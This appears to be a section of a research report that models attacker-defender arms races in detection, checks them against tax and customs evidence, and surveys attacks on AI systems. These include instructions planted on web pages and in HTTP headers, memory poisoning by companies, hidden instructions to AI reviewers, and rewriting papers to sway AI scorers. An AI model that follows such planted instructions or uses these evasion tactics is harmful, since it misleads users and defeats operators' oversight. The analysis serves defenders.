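Baha's model has one attacker and one defender. The attacker can buy a hiding technology that makes every attack undetectable, and the defender can buy a detection technology that makes attacks detectable again. Attacks are detectable only if the defender invested last. The attacker always knows whether attacks are detectable, but the defender has to guess.

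The attacker also chooses the size of the attack, for example how much data to steal. While attacks are detectable, an attack of size a pays

2√a − m × P × a

per year, where m is the monitoring rate and P is the penalty for each detection. A hidden attack pays 2√a. Suppose that no attack can be larger than 4. If mP is 1, the best detectable attack has size 1 and pays 1, whereas a hidden attacker goes to the maximum and gets 4. Hiding is thus worth 3 a year. Doubling mP to 2 cuts the best detectable attack to 0.25 and its payoff to 0.5. The hidden payoff is still 4, so the gain from hiding rises to 3.5.

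This can be enough to start an arms race. At an interest rate of 10%, a gain of 3 a year forever is worth 30, and a gain of 3.5 is worth 35. If the hiding technology costs 32, the attacker buys it only at the higher penalty. Baha calls the situation before the change an entente, a kind of mutual restraint. Neither side has a reason to invest, although they haven't agreed on anything and attacks of size 1 continue.

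When hiding takes few enough resources to be worthwhile, two other equilibria are possible. In one, complete hiding, the attacker would hide again as soon as the defender adopted a new detector, so the defender never adopts one and attacks stay at size 4. In the other, an arms race, both sides keep investing, and the attacker hides only some of the time. The defender prefers the arms race and the attacker prefers complete hiding, but the payoffs alone don't determine which will occur.

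During an arms race, a detection proves that the detector still works, while each week without one makes it a little more likely that the attacker has got past it. If a working detector would catch one attack a month on average, each month without a detection divides the odds that it still works by 2.72. A defender who starts 80% confident that it works is 60% confident after one such month, 35% after two and 17% after three. Eventually the defender replaces the detector and the cycle starts again. From this, Baha derives the testable prediction that detections should come in clusters, because each one shows that the defender can currently make another.

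An operator of an AI system seldom sees detections stop so clearly, because many attackers are active at once and crude attempts keep triggering the detector after a skilled attacker has learned to avoid it. Baha leaves the case of several attackers to later work. To use the method, an operator would have to count detections separately for each type of attack.

### Why monitoring and penalties stop being substitutes

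In the arms race, a hiding technology has to last just long enough to pay for itself. If it lasted longer, the attacker would always buy it, and if it lasted less long, the attacker never would. This fixes the time the defender waits before replacing a silent detector:

T = (1/r) × ln(g / (g − rF))

Here r is the interest rate, g is the yearly gain from hiding and F is the price of the hiding technology. With F at 10, the wait is 4.1 years when g is 3 and 3.4 years when g is 3.5. A heavier penalty raises the gain from hiding, so both sides have to spend more often.

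A numerical example makes a further effect of the penalty easier to see. Suppose a new detector costs the defender 1 and harm equals the size of the attack. Baha's draft does not finish the general proof that an arms race exists, but a direct calculation settles the cases below. Where more than one arms race is possible, the table gives the one best for the defender.

| Monitoring rate | Penalty | Size of a detectable attack | Chance that the attacker hides at the start of a cycle | Average attack size |
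|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 27% | 1.56 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.11 | always hides | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 7% | 0.73 |

Doubling the penalty makes detectable attacks much smaller but raises the average attack by over 40%. Smaller attacks set off the detector about once in four years instead of once a year, so the defender can infer very little from a lack of alarms. The defender becomes reluctant to pay for a new detector on such weak evidence, and the attacker can hide more often. At a penalty of 3, the defender learns so slowly that no arms race is possible and attacks stay hidden. This is Baha's limit to deterrence, the cutoff above which a higher penalty produces more fraud on average.

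Doubling the monitoring rate instead gives the attacker the same payoffs as doubling the penalty. But the detector goes off twice as often for attacks of the same size, so the defender notices sooner when the detector has stopped working. The attacker hides less, and the average attack shrinks to 0.73. Baha proves more generally that, in an arms race, if two policies give both sides the same immediate payoffs, the one with more frequent detections is better for the defender and no worse for the attacker.

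Baha's comparison leaves out the cost of detection, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Polinsky and Shavell's advice to save money with higher fines and less detection. Their argument depends on detection being expensive. A defender who cuts monitoring saves the cost of the checks but loses some of the information they would have produced, so the right amount of monitoring depends on the size of both. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) bases its model of enforcement on a similar feedback, in which the amount of monitoring affects the data available for directing later monitoring.

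The defender can also make attacks less valuable whether or not they are hidden. In Baha's border-control example, police in the cities reduce demand for smuggled drugs, which hurts smugglers however they cross the border. If demand halves in the calculation above, so that the attacker's gross gain becomes 2√(a/2), attacks shrink and hiding them is worth 2.3 a year instead of 3.

### Redesigning after every penalty

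Jin and colleagues start from the opposite worry. In their model, a regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm then decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and penalises the violation, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator has to detect the new version from scratch. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article with a closely related framework, separates detecting conduct from recognising it and ties enforcement's success to how quickly an agency learns new patterns. It applies the idea to phishing, robocalls and investment scams as well as antitrust.

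Jin and colleagues find three equilibria when penalties are limited in size. The firm may comply fully, do harm until the regulator recognises it and then stop, or keep redesigning forever. A simplified version shows what separates them. Suppose a violation earns the firm 10 a month until the regulator recognises it, the penalty is 5 and a redesign costs 15. A redesign pays only if the new version earns more than 20, so it must go unrecognised for more than two months.

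If recognition takes six months, the firm redesigns every time. If the regulator invests in AI and cuts this to three months, it handles four cases a year instead of two. But each version still earns 30 and costs 20, so the firm keeps redesigning. Some version is always in operation, and harm stays at 10 a month. Once recognition takes less than two months, the firm stops redesigning. It still commits the original violation, which needed no redesign, and gives up when the regulator recognises it. The firm complies from the start only when recognition takes less than half a month.

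Investment that doesn't cut the time needed to recognise a new version to below two months therefore creates more work without reducing harm. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. The firm can also use AI to make redesign cheaper. If the cost falls from 15 to 5, the regulator has to recognise new versions within one month to stop the firm.

A partial investment looks less wasteful when violators differ. A smaller firm that earns 5 a month from the same violation needs four months to recover the cost of a redesign and the penalty. Cutting recognition time from six months to three stops this firm but not the larger one. An operator who faces thousands of attackers with different stakes should expect gradual gains, with congestion concentrated among those with the most to gain or the cheapest redesigns.

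Human review can make congestion worse. Suppose an operator receives a million requests a week, 1,000 of which are manipulation, and its reviewers can check 1,000 flagged requests a week. A classifier that flags 60% of the manipulation and 0.04% of legitimate requests produces about 600 real cases and 400 false positives, and the reviewers can check them all. The operator then loosens the classifier so that it flags 80% of the manipulation but also 0.2% of legitimate requests, which produces about 800 real cases and 2,000 false positives. If the reviewers check 1,000 of these flags at random, they confirm about 286 real cases, fewer than half as many as before.

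If the operator instead kept detection at 80% and cut the false positive rate to 0.02%, the same reviewers would confirm all 800. Jin and colleagues conclude that when review capacity is the bottleneck, the precision of the AI's flags matters as much as its detection rate. A backlog also gives attackers time. In the example above, a queue that adds one month to the six-week recognition time makes redesign profitable again.

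### Defence that attackers can erode

Bono's attacker doesn't switch between visible and hidden. Investment in AI makes attacks more powerful and also wears down the defence, for example by learning to evade a detector or by flooding the people who sort through its alerts. The chance of a successful breach is

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

where q₀ is the chance with no AI on either side, h is the power that the attacker's AI adds (starting at 1), d is the defender's investment and s is the defender's capacity to use the signals it receives. The effectiveness of each unit of defence, δ, falls as the attacker invests.

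With q₀ at one half and a defence term δds of 3, the breach chance is 20%. It rises to 27% if the attacker raises h to 1.5, and to 37.5% if the same investment also halves δ. The further increase is possible only because there is a defence to erode, so building a defence can encourage attackers to invest.

To see the whole response, suppose a breach brings the attacker 100 and each unit of AI investment costs 5. Let h equal the square root of one plus the investment, and let δ fall in proportion to one plus the investment. Defence strength in the table is δds before any erosion.

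| Defence strength | Attacker's best investment | Breach chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 61% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 57% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 46% |
| 20 | 4.8 | 35% |
| 30 | 3.9 | 24% |
| 40 | 0 | 2% |

With no defence, the attacker's first unit of AI adds 8.6 points to the breach chance, a gain worth 8.6. With a defence of 2, it adds 16.4 points because it also weakens the defence. With a defence of 40, the attacker starts so far behind that the first unit adds only 3.9 points, which is worth less than the unit costs, and buying more doesn't help. The breach chance falls with each row down the table, even where the attacker invests more, as in Majumdar and Chavan's race to find weaknesses.

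The outcome depends heavily on how quickly the attacker can erode the defence. Bono finds that if erosion is slow, the attacker soon gives up on AI, but if it is fast, both sides end up investing heavily. When the speed of erosion is limited, the two sides' investments settle at the same levels regardless of where they start. A defender who delays investing eventually reaches the same level but suffers more breaches before then.

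### Sharing signals between channels

An AI system has many channels, such as web pages, uploaded files, stored memories and customer accounts. A team of analysts with a fixed number of hours has less time for each channel as channels multiply. Bono argues that the defender can make up for this by using what it learns in one channel to improve detection in the others. If the team's capacity divides equally among N channels, the effective capacity for each is

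(s / N) × (1 + γ(N − 1))

where γ runs from 0, when channels share nothing, to 1, when every signal is as useful elsewhere as where it arose. With ten channels and no sharing, each gets a tenth of s. Sharing at γ = 0.2 raises this to 28%, and full sharing restores the whole of s.

Bono describes full sharing as completely neutralising the attacker's advantage from having many channels. That is true of Bono's measure, which compares how much one more unit of investment achieves for each side, but not of the chance of a breach. With a total defence strength of 10, an attacker who hasn't invested in AI, and q₀ at one half as before, a single channel has an 8% chance of a breach. With ten channels and no sharing, each has a 33% chance, and the chance that at least one is breached is 98%. Full sharing brings each channel back to 8%, but the chance that at least one of the ten is breached is still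 58%. Sharing therefore helps a great deal, and closing a channel the operator doesn't need would reduce the risk further.

The same reasoning applies between companies. A single company may see a few hundred ordinary-looking accounts where several companies together would see one campaign. But a company that contributes signals bears the cost alone while everyone benefits, so Bono expects companies to share too little and to spend too much on private defences that merely send attackers to someone else. Bono bases these expectations on general economic reasoning and doesn't derive them from a model with several defenders. Bono's model also leaves out the cost of sharing.

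### Which advice applies

The warnings about too much and too little enforcement concern penalties and monitoring, respectively. In Baha's model, a higher penalty hurts only attackers whom the defender can already detect, so it increases the advantage of staying hidden. In Jin and colleagues' model, extra monitoring shortens the life of every redesigned violation, including those the firm hasn't invented yet. An operator could heed both warnings by working to recognise new methods quickly rather than raising penalties on known ones.

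The models also differ in whether the defender can commit to a policy in advance. Jin and colleagues' regulator can, but Baha's defender decides afresh at every moment, which is why the higher penalty backfires. At a penalty of 2, the attacker recovers the cost of the hiding technology in 3.4 years. If the defender promised to replace the detector every three years, whether or not it seemed to be working, and the attacker believed it, the attacker would never recover that cost. Attacks would stay at 0.25 and new detectors would cost about 0.33 a year, for a total of 0.58. Without the promise, attacks average 1.56, before counting any detectors. The promise is hard to keep because, if it succeeds, the defender has to keep paying to replace detectors that still work.

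Bono gets a milder result because the old defence erodes gradually and some of it always survives. If an attacker's investment made the defence worthless all at once, adding more of the same defence would achieve nothing, and the defender would be back in Baha's situation. An operator can check which case applies by testing the current detector on a method that is new to it. Strengthening the detector is worthwhile if it still catches a fair share of attempts, but if it catches almost none, the money should go into faster recognition.

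The most useful comparison is between how long a new method goes unrecognised and how long it takes to earn back its development cost. Operators can estimate the first from old logs by finding the earliest use of a method they now recognise, although this leaves out methods they have never found. To estimate the second, they need the attacker's development cost, monthly gain and likely penalty, which are all harder to observe, and they need to know whether the attacker pays the development cost once or after every detection. They can work out from their own records how many cases reviewers confirm per hour and how many detections a working detector should produce in an ordinary week.

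Whether quick detection can make an attack unprofitable depends on the method. Getting false articles into training data takes months of work before it earns anything, so catching them quickly could plausibly remove the profit. Rewording a planted instruction takes minutes, and the new version may bring in customers the same day. No reviewer is fast enough to prevent that, so the operator has to block more attempts or make each success worth less.

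## Checking the prediction against tax, customs and crime

Governments have often tightened enforcement against one form of cheating but not others, and economists have studied how people responded. Their results are a check on the models of attackers, which use invented numbers.

A good test needs a sudden increase in enforcement, a similar group that the increase didn't affect, and a record of what people did instead. The record is the hardest to get, because an alternative that authorities seldom catch leaves few traces. Researchers can usually measure only the alternatives they thought to look for, so they may miss some of the displacement.

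### Moving elsewhere or changing method

Much of the research on displacement is about street crime. When police concentrate on one area, a robber might move a few streets away or wait until the patrol leaves. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire*, reports that earlier studies typically found little or no displacement. The studies Yang cites cover policing of robberies on the New York subway, police deployments after a terrorist attack, and higher drinking ages in US states, which led to a small shift from alcohol to marijuana.

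Policing one area can even reduce crime in the streets around it, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. One of the studies on Yang's list, by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, examined a similar effect from Lojack, a tracking device hidden in cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have the device, so it also gives some protection to cars without it.

These findings are good news for police forces, but they provide little evidence about subtle methods. A robber who moves two streets away commits the same crime in the same way, and a patrol that follows will catch him as easily as before. The same is true of a drunk driver who takes a side road around a police checkpoint. The worked example predicts instead that people will adopt a method the police would seldom catch even if they were looking in the right place. Changing method also tends to take more money and planning than changing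 streets, so a robber's failure to move is weak evidence about what a company or a smuggling ring would do. The best evidence on changes of method comes from tax and customs.

### More revenue and more costs in Ecuador

Companies in Ecuador pay tax on their profit, so they can cheat by reporting too little revenue or too many costs. In 2011 the tax authority began comparing reported revenue with outside records on a large scale. It added up the purchases that each company's customers reported and supplemented the total with card sales, customs data and bank records. It then sent almost 8,000 emails, in three rounds, asking companies that had reported less revenue than the outside records showed to correct old returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines how the companies responded.

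Most of the companies did nothing, and only 11% to 19% filed an amended return, depending on the tax year. Some never received the email, but the authority also had little power over companies that ignored it. It could prosecute them only if it had delivered a written notice in person, which was too expensive on this scale. These companies were in much the same position as the distiller with a cheap account who keeps half the gain. Detection had almost no consequences for them, so they neither stopped nor switched to subtler methods.

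When the email included the authority's own figure, companies that corrected their revenue came close to matching it, adding 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. In the first round, when the email didn't include the figure, they added only 36 cents. They also reported 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue. A discrepancy of $100,000 thus led to about $93,000 more revenue, $89,000 more costs and less than $4,000 of additional taxable profit.

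Costs were harder to check than revenue because outside records only set a minimum for each. If customers report buying $250,000 of goods from a company that declares revenue of $190,000, something is wrong. But a company trying to avoid tax declares costs that are too high, and suppliers' reports can't expose that because the extra might be real spending with a supplier who didn't report the sale. The authority has to send an auditor to find out, which is the expense that outside records were supposed to save. The companies most often added to a line called "Other Administrative Costs". They also favoured items such as legal and consulting services over production costs, which are easier for the authority to verify.

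An honest company that had forgotten some of its sales might also have forgotten the costs that went with them. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that this explains much. Of the companies that received an email, 28% had originally reported no revenue, and the profit margin on the newly declared business was unrelated to the margin on the original return.

Still, some of the added costs were probably real. About a quarter of all company returns in Ecuador declared lower costs than outside records showed. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that companies may do this to look small, since the authority decides whom to audit partly by comparing profit with revenue. A company forced to admit its true revenue could then safely declare costs it had left out. The figure of 96 cents therefore measures how much of the extra revenue was offset by costs, not how much fraud moved from one line to the other.

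Ecuador lost far more tax to companies that ignored the authority than to companies that added costs, so displacement wasn't its biggest problem. If every company in the two later rounds had accepted the authority's revenue figure and changed nothing else, they would have owed $193 million more in tax. The companies that amended their returns would have owed only $23 million of this, and the emails brought in about $2 million.

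Carrillo and colleagues had no randomly selected control group, so they compared each company's return before and after the email. This seems reasonable because companies that received no email hardly ever amended old returns. But the tax authority chose companies partly for the size of their discrepancies, so the companies it emailed weren't typical. The emails also concerned past years, so a company could change only its paperwork. In later years it could also arrange its business to leave fewer outside records.

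### Another import route in the Philippines

Yang's own study is about import duties, which importers can reduce by understating a shipment's value. Customs officers who notice may take a bribe to ignore it. To get an independent valuation, the Philippine government hired private firms to inspect goods before they left the country of origin. In 1989 the inspections covered nine Asian countries but exempted shipments with a declared value below $5,000. Importers avoided inspection by splitting large shipments or declaring values below the threshold.

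The government cut the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November, both times without warning. Imports from the rest of the world needed no inspection until 1992, so Yang could use them for comparison.

One other exemption still let licensed manufacturers in special export zones import materials without paying duty, and the inspectors didn't check those shipments. An importer with a front company in a zone, or a friend there, could bring goods in duty-free and sell them on the domestic market. People in the Philippines told Yang that this happened.

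| Share of imports by value | Inspected countries, before | Inspected countries, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared at $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Sent to export zones | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

In Yang's main estimate, the lower limits reduced the share of imports in small shipments by 1.7 percentage points and raised the share going to the zones by 2.7 points. Yang couldn't reject the possibility that total duty avoidance had stayed the same.

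That result is uncertain. The total rose by an estimated 1 point, but the standard error implies a range from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.5. The move into the zones is more certain. Even at the bottom of its range, about 0.7 points, it would offset two-fifths of the drop in small shipments.

The government also lost money. Yang calculates that it gained $21.9 million in duty on goods that importers would previously have declared as small shipments and lost $33.3 million through the zones. The extra inspections cost $28 million. After minor savings, the government was $36.8 million worse off over 15 months. The net loss of duty depends on the uncertain estimate that the zones gained more than small shipments lost. Even if the two changes had been equal, the government would still have lost more than $20 million because of the inspection fees.

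Displacement was greatest for goods with high tariffs and large import volumes. For a product with average import volume, a tariff 10 percentage points higher meant an extra 1.6% of imports moved to the zones. This suggests that importers were trying to avoid duty, not just inspection delays.

Yang explains the pattern by the fixed cost of entering a zone. In Yang's model, an importer owes a total duty D and decides what share s of it to avoid. The profit from smuggling is

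D × s − c × s² − F

where F is the fixed cost of the method and c determines how quickly costs rise as the importer smuggles more. The best share is D / 2c, and the resulting profit is D² / 4c − F.

Suppose that c is $100,000 for splitting shipments and $50,000 for using a zone, and that only the zone has a fixed cost, of $9,000. An importer that owes $55,000 earns about $7,600 by splitting shipments and $6,100 through a zone, so it splits its shipments and smuggles 27.5% of its goods. If inspections double the cost of splitting, its profit from splitting drops to $3,800, so it moves to the zone and doubles its smuggling to 55%. An importer that owes $40,000 would lose $1,000 by using a zone, so it continues to split shipments but halves its smuggling from 20% to 10%.

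Yang's data can't rule out that some manufacturers moved to a zone and really used their materials there, which is legal. The government would still lose the duty, but those manufacturers would have switched from fraud to lawful avoidance. The data also omit goods that importers brought in without going through customs, so total displacement may have been larger.

### Paying for advice in Chile

Multinational companies can also reduce their taxes by moving profits to countries with lower taxes. For example, a Chilean subsidiary might pay an inflated price for services from a sister company in one of those countries. The newsletter summary *Tax Enforcement* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2022) describes how Chile tried to limit this in 2011. Multinationals had to report much more about their international payments, the law made pricing rules easier to enforce, and the tax authority put more resources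 into enforcing them.

*The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning* (Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues, 2026) found from tax and customs records that the reform did not reduce multinationals' transfers to lower-tax countries or significantly raise tax payments. That alone would not be evidence of displacement, since a reform can fail because companies ignore it. But interviews with tax advisers and data on people's employment histories revealed a drastic increase in consulting services, so companies were evidently paying for help in getting round the new rules. In an earlier version of the study, Bustos and colleagues used the interviews to identify a common planning strategy and then confirmed it in the data.

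Sanchirico's point that money spent on hiding is part of the punishment applies here, though the money went to consultants rather than the state. Much of what the consultants arranged may have been legal. The Chilean evidence therefore concerns a move from payments that could be challenged under the new rules to payments that couldn't, which isn't necessarily a move to better-hidden crime.

### Wealth that left the banks

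The largest recent change in tax enforcement concerns foreign bank accounts. Until about ten years ago, a tax authority that wanted to know about a resident's account abroad had to ask the other country and give grounds for suspicion. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which countries agreed on in 2014, banks identify accounts that belong to foreign residents and report them every year to their own government, which passes the information to the tax authority where the owner lives. The standard covers bank deposits, securities and some insurance, but not property or, so far, crypto-assets.

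Much of the response to the reforms was deterrence. Before them, owners hid more than 90% of offshore financial wealth from their tax authorities, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory research centre. An analysis of Danish tax data found that the new reporting closed about 70% of the country's offshore tax gap. People mostly kept their money abroad, but the tax office could now see it. Results elsewhere may be worse, since tax havens still report about 40% less wealth than they are estimated to hold.

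Some of the money moved into property. In *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth* (2022), Bomare and Le Guern Herry examined more than 143,000 purchases of property in England and Wales by foreign companies. The land registry records where each company is incorporated but not who owns it, so they used the Panama Papers and other leaked files to find out which tax havens people from different regions prefer (Europeans often use Luxembourg and Malta, for example). They then compared purchases through havens popular in countries that had signed up for the standard with purchases through other havens. The two groups followed similar trends for 14 years but diverged sharply once countries committed to the standard.

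The leaked files also identified the owners for almost 4% of the purchases. Those who lived in participating countries increased their purchases significantly more than the others. Many were British residents buying property in their own country through a foreign company.

Bomare and Le Guern Herry estimated that the resulting investment in England and Wales was £16 billion to £19 billion between 2013 and 2016. They extrapolated that 24% to 27% of the money that left tax havens because of the standard went into property worldwide. Parrinello's newer estimates cover only UK property, and put the investment at about $45 billion and the share of the money that left the havens at 9%. Both sets of estimates are rough. The land registry had prices for only 36% of the purchases in the 2022 study, so Bomare and Le Guern Herry had to predict the rest. On either estimate, most of the money that left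 the havens did not go into the property being measured.

Some of the money went home under disclosure schemes, and some moved to the United States, which doesn't participate in the reporting standard. In street crime, a change of place leaves the method as detectable as before. But moving a bank account to a country that doesn't report makes it harder for the owner's tax authority to detect, so the change of place is also a change to a subtler method. Buying a second citizenship can have the same effect, because the bank may then send its report to the wrong country. After countries began to sell citizenship, deposits in tax havens from those countries rose by about 50%.

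Other gaps in the standard are better evidence that people could avoid reporting than that the standard pushed them to change methods. Leaked data from one bank in the Isle of Man showed that the bank itself didn't have to report 81% of the wealth held by residents of participating countries. The rules passed that duty to funds, trust companies and other smaller firms, some of which the account owners controlled. But many of these arrangements may have existed before the standard, so we can't infer from their present size how many people adopted them because of it.

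People may not switch methods when enforcement also covers the substitute. In 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the UK passed a law that required foreign companies owning British property to name their real owners in a public register. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025) found in *The End of Londongrad* that property purchases by companies from tax havens then fell compared with purchases by other foreign companies. They found no sign that investors had switched to suspicious British companies instead.

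To check whether sanctions on Russians had caused the fall, Collin and colleagues left out the havens that Russians favour, and the fall persisted. The amount of property held through havens fell by only about 5% relative to the comparison group, partly because companies could comply formally without revealing their owners, and many kept them off the register. Holdings fell less in havens with more companies that protect anonymity. In an earlier study of a US pilot programme with poor checks on the information, the same researchers found no fall in investment.

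### Evaders who came forward

Norway allows people to disclose hidden foreign assets without penalties or criminal charges. As the government stepped up enforcement, many wealthy people did so. In *Tax evasion and tax avoidance*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues found that these people's tax payments rose by 30% when they disclosed and stayed higher, and that these people did not make more use of legal ways to reduce their taxes afterwards.

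Studies of similar amnesties found much the same. *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (2026) found that Swiss evaders' declared wealth rose by about 50% when they entered the amnesty and stayed at the new level. Dutch participants reported around 60% more wealth, and *Offshore Tax Evasion and Wealth Inequality* found only a modest increase in their use of legal avoidance. Collin and colleagues also cite two studies in which a greater chance of discovery led people with hidden wealth to start complying.

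This is strong evidence against the idea that enforcement always drives people to another method. Wealthy taxpayers can afford advisers, so legal avoidance would have been an obvious next step. But the amnesty studies cover people who chose to come forward. Someone who planned to move a secret account into London property had no reason to apply for amnesty. The participants had also just given the tax office a list of their assets, so hiding them again would have been riskier.

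The amnesty studies and the property study probably describe different people. The models predict that when evaders differ in what they stand to gain, some will quit and others will switch methods. None of the studies can show how large each group is, because people who found a hiding place that researchers didn't check are counted in neither. A tax authority can make a better estimate by auditing people at random, as the United States does, though even an auditor may not find everything.

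The terms of an amnesty may affect how many people stop evading tax. Bomare and Le Guern Herry found no peak in British disclosures around 2014, whereas Norway had one. They think this is partly because British evaders had to pay penalties when they came forward and Norwegian evaders didn't. If so, penalties for confessing can push people toward subtler methods, as penalties for getting caught can.

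### What made displacement large or small

A close substitute made switching easier. Ecuadorian companies only had to fill in another line of the same form, and Philippine importers could buy the same goods from the same countries. For someone who already had an offshore company, a house in London was a familiar kind of investment. But Collin and colleagues found no move into British companies when the rules for foreign companies changed, possibly because Britain had required its own companies to name their owners since 2016.

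The cost of concealment also mattered, but only relative to what people had to lose. In Ecuador it was close to zero, because companies could add costs to an amended tax return without supporting documents. Entering an export zone or hiring tax consultants cost much more, but displacement was still large among importers and multinationals with enough business to spread the expense. Once an importer had a front company in a zone, each further shipment cost little and faced little scrutiny. Yang expects organised groups to be especially prone to this kind of displacement because they can raise the money to start. For example, more searches of air passengers may deter a small drug smuggler, but a large organisation can hide its drugs in a shipping container of legal goods.

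The countries and offences compared here differ in many other ways, so the comparisons can't show how much each condition contributes. The Philippine study comes closest to doing so, because the goods in it faced the same new rule and displacement still varied with the tariff and the volume of trade.

In Ecuador, the Philippines and offshore finance, the authorities had also strengthened enforcement against only one form of evasion. Ecuador checked revenue but not costs, the Philippines inspected small shipments but not the zones, and banks reported accounts but not houses. Wider coverage leaves evaders fewer alternatives, which probably helps explain why automatic reporting worked so well in Denmark despite its gaps. The reporting standard covers most kinds of financial asset, and 125 tax administrations now take part. As of January 2026, 76 countries had also committed to exchanging information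 on crypto-assets, but only 26 had committed to doing so for property, and those 26 don't expect to start until 2028.

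## Checking the prediction against attacks on AI systems

Yang could trace what Philippine importers did because customs officers had recorded every declared shipment. Nobody keeps a comparable record of attacks on AI systems. The evidence comes from researchers' web searches, experiments, and companies' accounts of attacks on themselves. Most of it is less than two years old.

Four questions help sort the evidence: whether enforcement rose before attackers changed their methods, whether the overt method declined, whether a subtler one grew, and whether anyone measured net harm. A decline in the overt method fits deterrence as well as displacement, and even clear evidence of displacement doesn't show whether the defender ended up better off.

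| Case | Enforcement rose first | Overt method declined | Subtler method grew | Net harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted on web pages | Unclear | No, it probably grew | Unknown | No |
| Instructions planted in assistants' memory | Yes | Some attempts stopped working | Unknown | No |
| Hidden instructions in research papers | Yes | Unknown | Only in experiments | No |
| Telltale words in AI-written text | Gradually | Yes | Unclear | No |
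| Distillation campaigns | Yes | Yes, after growing at first | Some signs | In part |

### Planted instructions that nobody bothered to disguise

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions on the web. Most were invisible to people, but very little about them suggests that detection had pushed anyone toward subtlety. About 99% are direct instructions for the model to drop its task and do something else. More than 6,500 are in an HTTP header, which the server sends before the page, under a name that marks it as a message for AI. A site owner worried about filters would be unlikely to label an instruction this way.

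Many site owners had also left their instructions alone for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues took pages that contained an instruction in October 2025 and looked for older copies in the Internet Archive. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an instruction then. Because the sample leaves out owners who removed an instruction before October 2025, it is better evidence of how old the surviving instructions are than of how long a typical one lasts. In January 2026, the researchers rechecked the instructions placed in the body of a page and found that about a third were gone, for reasons such as an expired job listing or a changed form.

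Meanwhile, the overt method seems to have been spreading. Khodayari and colleagues cite an analysis in which Google found a 32% increase in malicious planted instructions between November 2025 and February 2026.

Site owners have little reason to stop planting instructions, even though closed commercial models followed them only 0.6% of the time in the summarising trials. Leaving a line of text on a page takes almost no effort, and nobody punishes the owner when a model ignores it. If AI systems read the page 1,000 times a year, a 0.6% success rate still gives six successes. These owners will put work into a subtler method only if a success is worth a lot to them, and for most it probably isn't. About 10% of the instructions promoted a product, a person or a source. Most of the others tried to disrupt any AI that read the page, keep it from reusing the content, or expose automated visitors.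 Only 48 promoted a job candidate, and 13 tried to extract secrets.

Subtler instructions do exist. Khodayari and colleagues mention a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks on disguised and changing instructions in its own traffic data. A search for known English phrases would miss most of these, along with instructions in other languages or inside images. A site can also show an instruction only to the AI system it targets and a harmless page to everyone else, including researchers. The third question therefore can't be answered from the web data.

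The 31 companies that planted notes in assistants' memory had more to gain, since they were selling something. They also faced an increase in enforcement. Microsoft reports that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour, so some attempts had stopped working. We don't know whether attempts also became rarer. All the requests that Microsoft found contained wording such as "remember" or "trusted source", and Microsoft published these terms so that security teams could search for them. Companies can read the list too, so if a second search with the same terms found only ten companies, the other 21 might have given up or changed their wording.

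Most of these companies would not have to work out a new method, because they can use a ready-made tool. Its maker can change the wording for every customer with one update, so each customer has to do almost nothing to conceal the manipulation. A shopkeeper with no technical skill could therefore switch to a subtler method without noticing.

### Research papers with a message for the reviewer

Some researchers who review papers for scientific journals and conferences now use AI to help, which gives authors a reason to try to influence the AI. In July 2025 an audit by Lin found 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, often in white or microscopic text. The instructions asked for a favourable assessment or for particular comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses this audit in a survey of 230 publications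 and institutional records on how AI is changing the writing and reviewing of papers.

In response, AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, now treats hidden instructions of this kind as misconduct. Other conferences screen submissions automatically and pass suspicious ones to senior staff. They can catch white text as easily as in the job applicant's CV, because software can compare the text visible on the page with the text extracted from the file.

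Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. Yang and colleagues (not the Yang who studied Philippine customs) kept a paper's scientific evidence fixed and repeatedly rewrote its presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. By their measure, the attack succeeded 75% of the time, and scores rose by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. Changes to the discussion and to the comparison with earlier work helped most. The AI reviewers sometimes softened or dropped their criticism of a weakness that was still there. Baumann and colleagues found a smaller gain, 0.45 points, from rewriting papers without changing their scientific content.

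This subtle method takes little effort, because an AI can do the rewriting, and carries little risk, because no conference punishes authors for writing well. A reviewer who sees only the final version can't tell whether the author was trying to explain the work or to get a better assessment from an AI, and often the author will have been trying to do both. Wang and colleagues call it manipulation when the assessment improves but the evidence doesn't, but a conference would need the earlier drafts to check this.

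AI reviewers may also reward rewriting more reliably than better science. Dycke and Gurevych made 931 edited versions of 133 accepted papers. In 391 versions, the edit broke the support for an important claim, while the other edits did not affect the soundness of the work. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, so an author seeking a higher score from one of these reviewers would have little reason to fix a broken argument.

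A subtler method exists, works in experiments and takes little effort, so the worked example predicts that authors will switch to it. But there is hardly any evidence that they have done so because of the new rules. Wang and colleagues found that studies rarely follow the whole sequence, from a conference introducing a defence to authors changing their behaviour and the conference adjusting again. One comparison found that AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one. The researchers didn't have the policies' adoption dates, so this is weak evidence that the policies had no effect. The result does fit the model, which predicts that a rule will deter few people if violations are unlikely to be detected.

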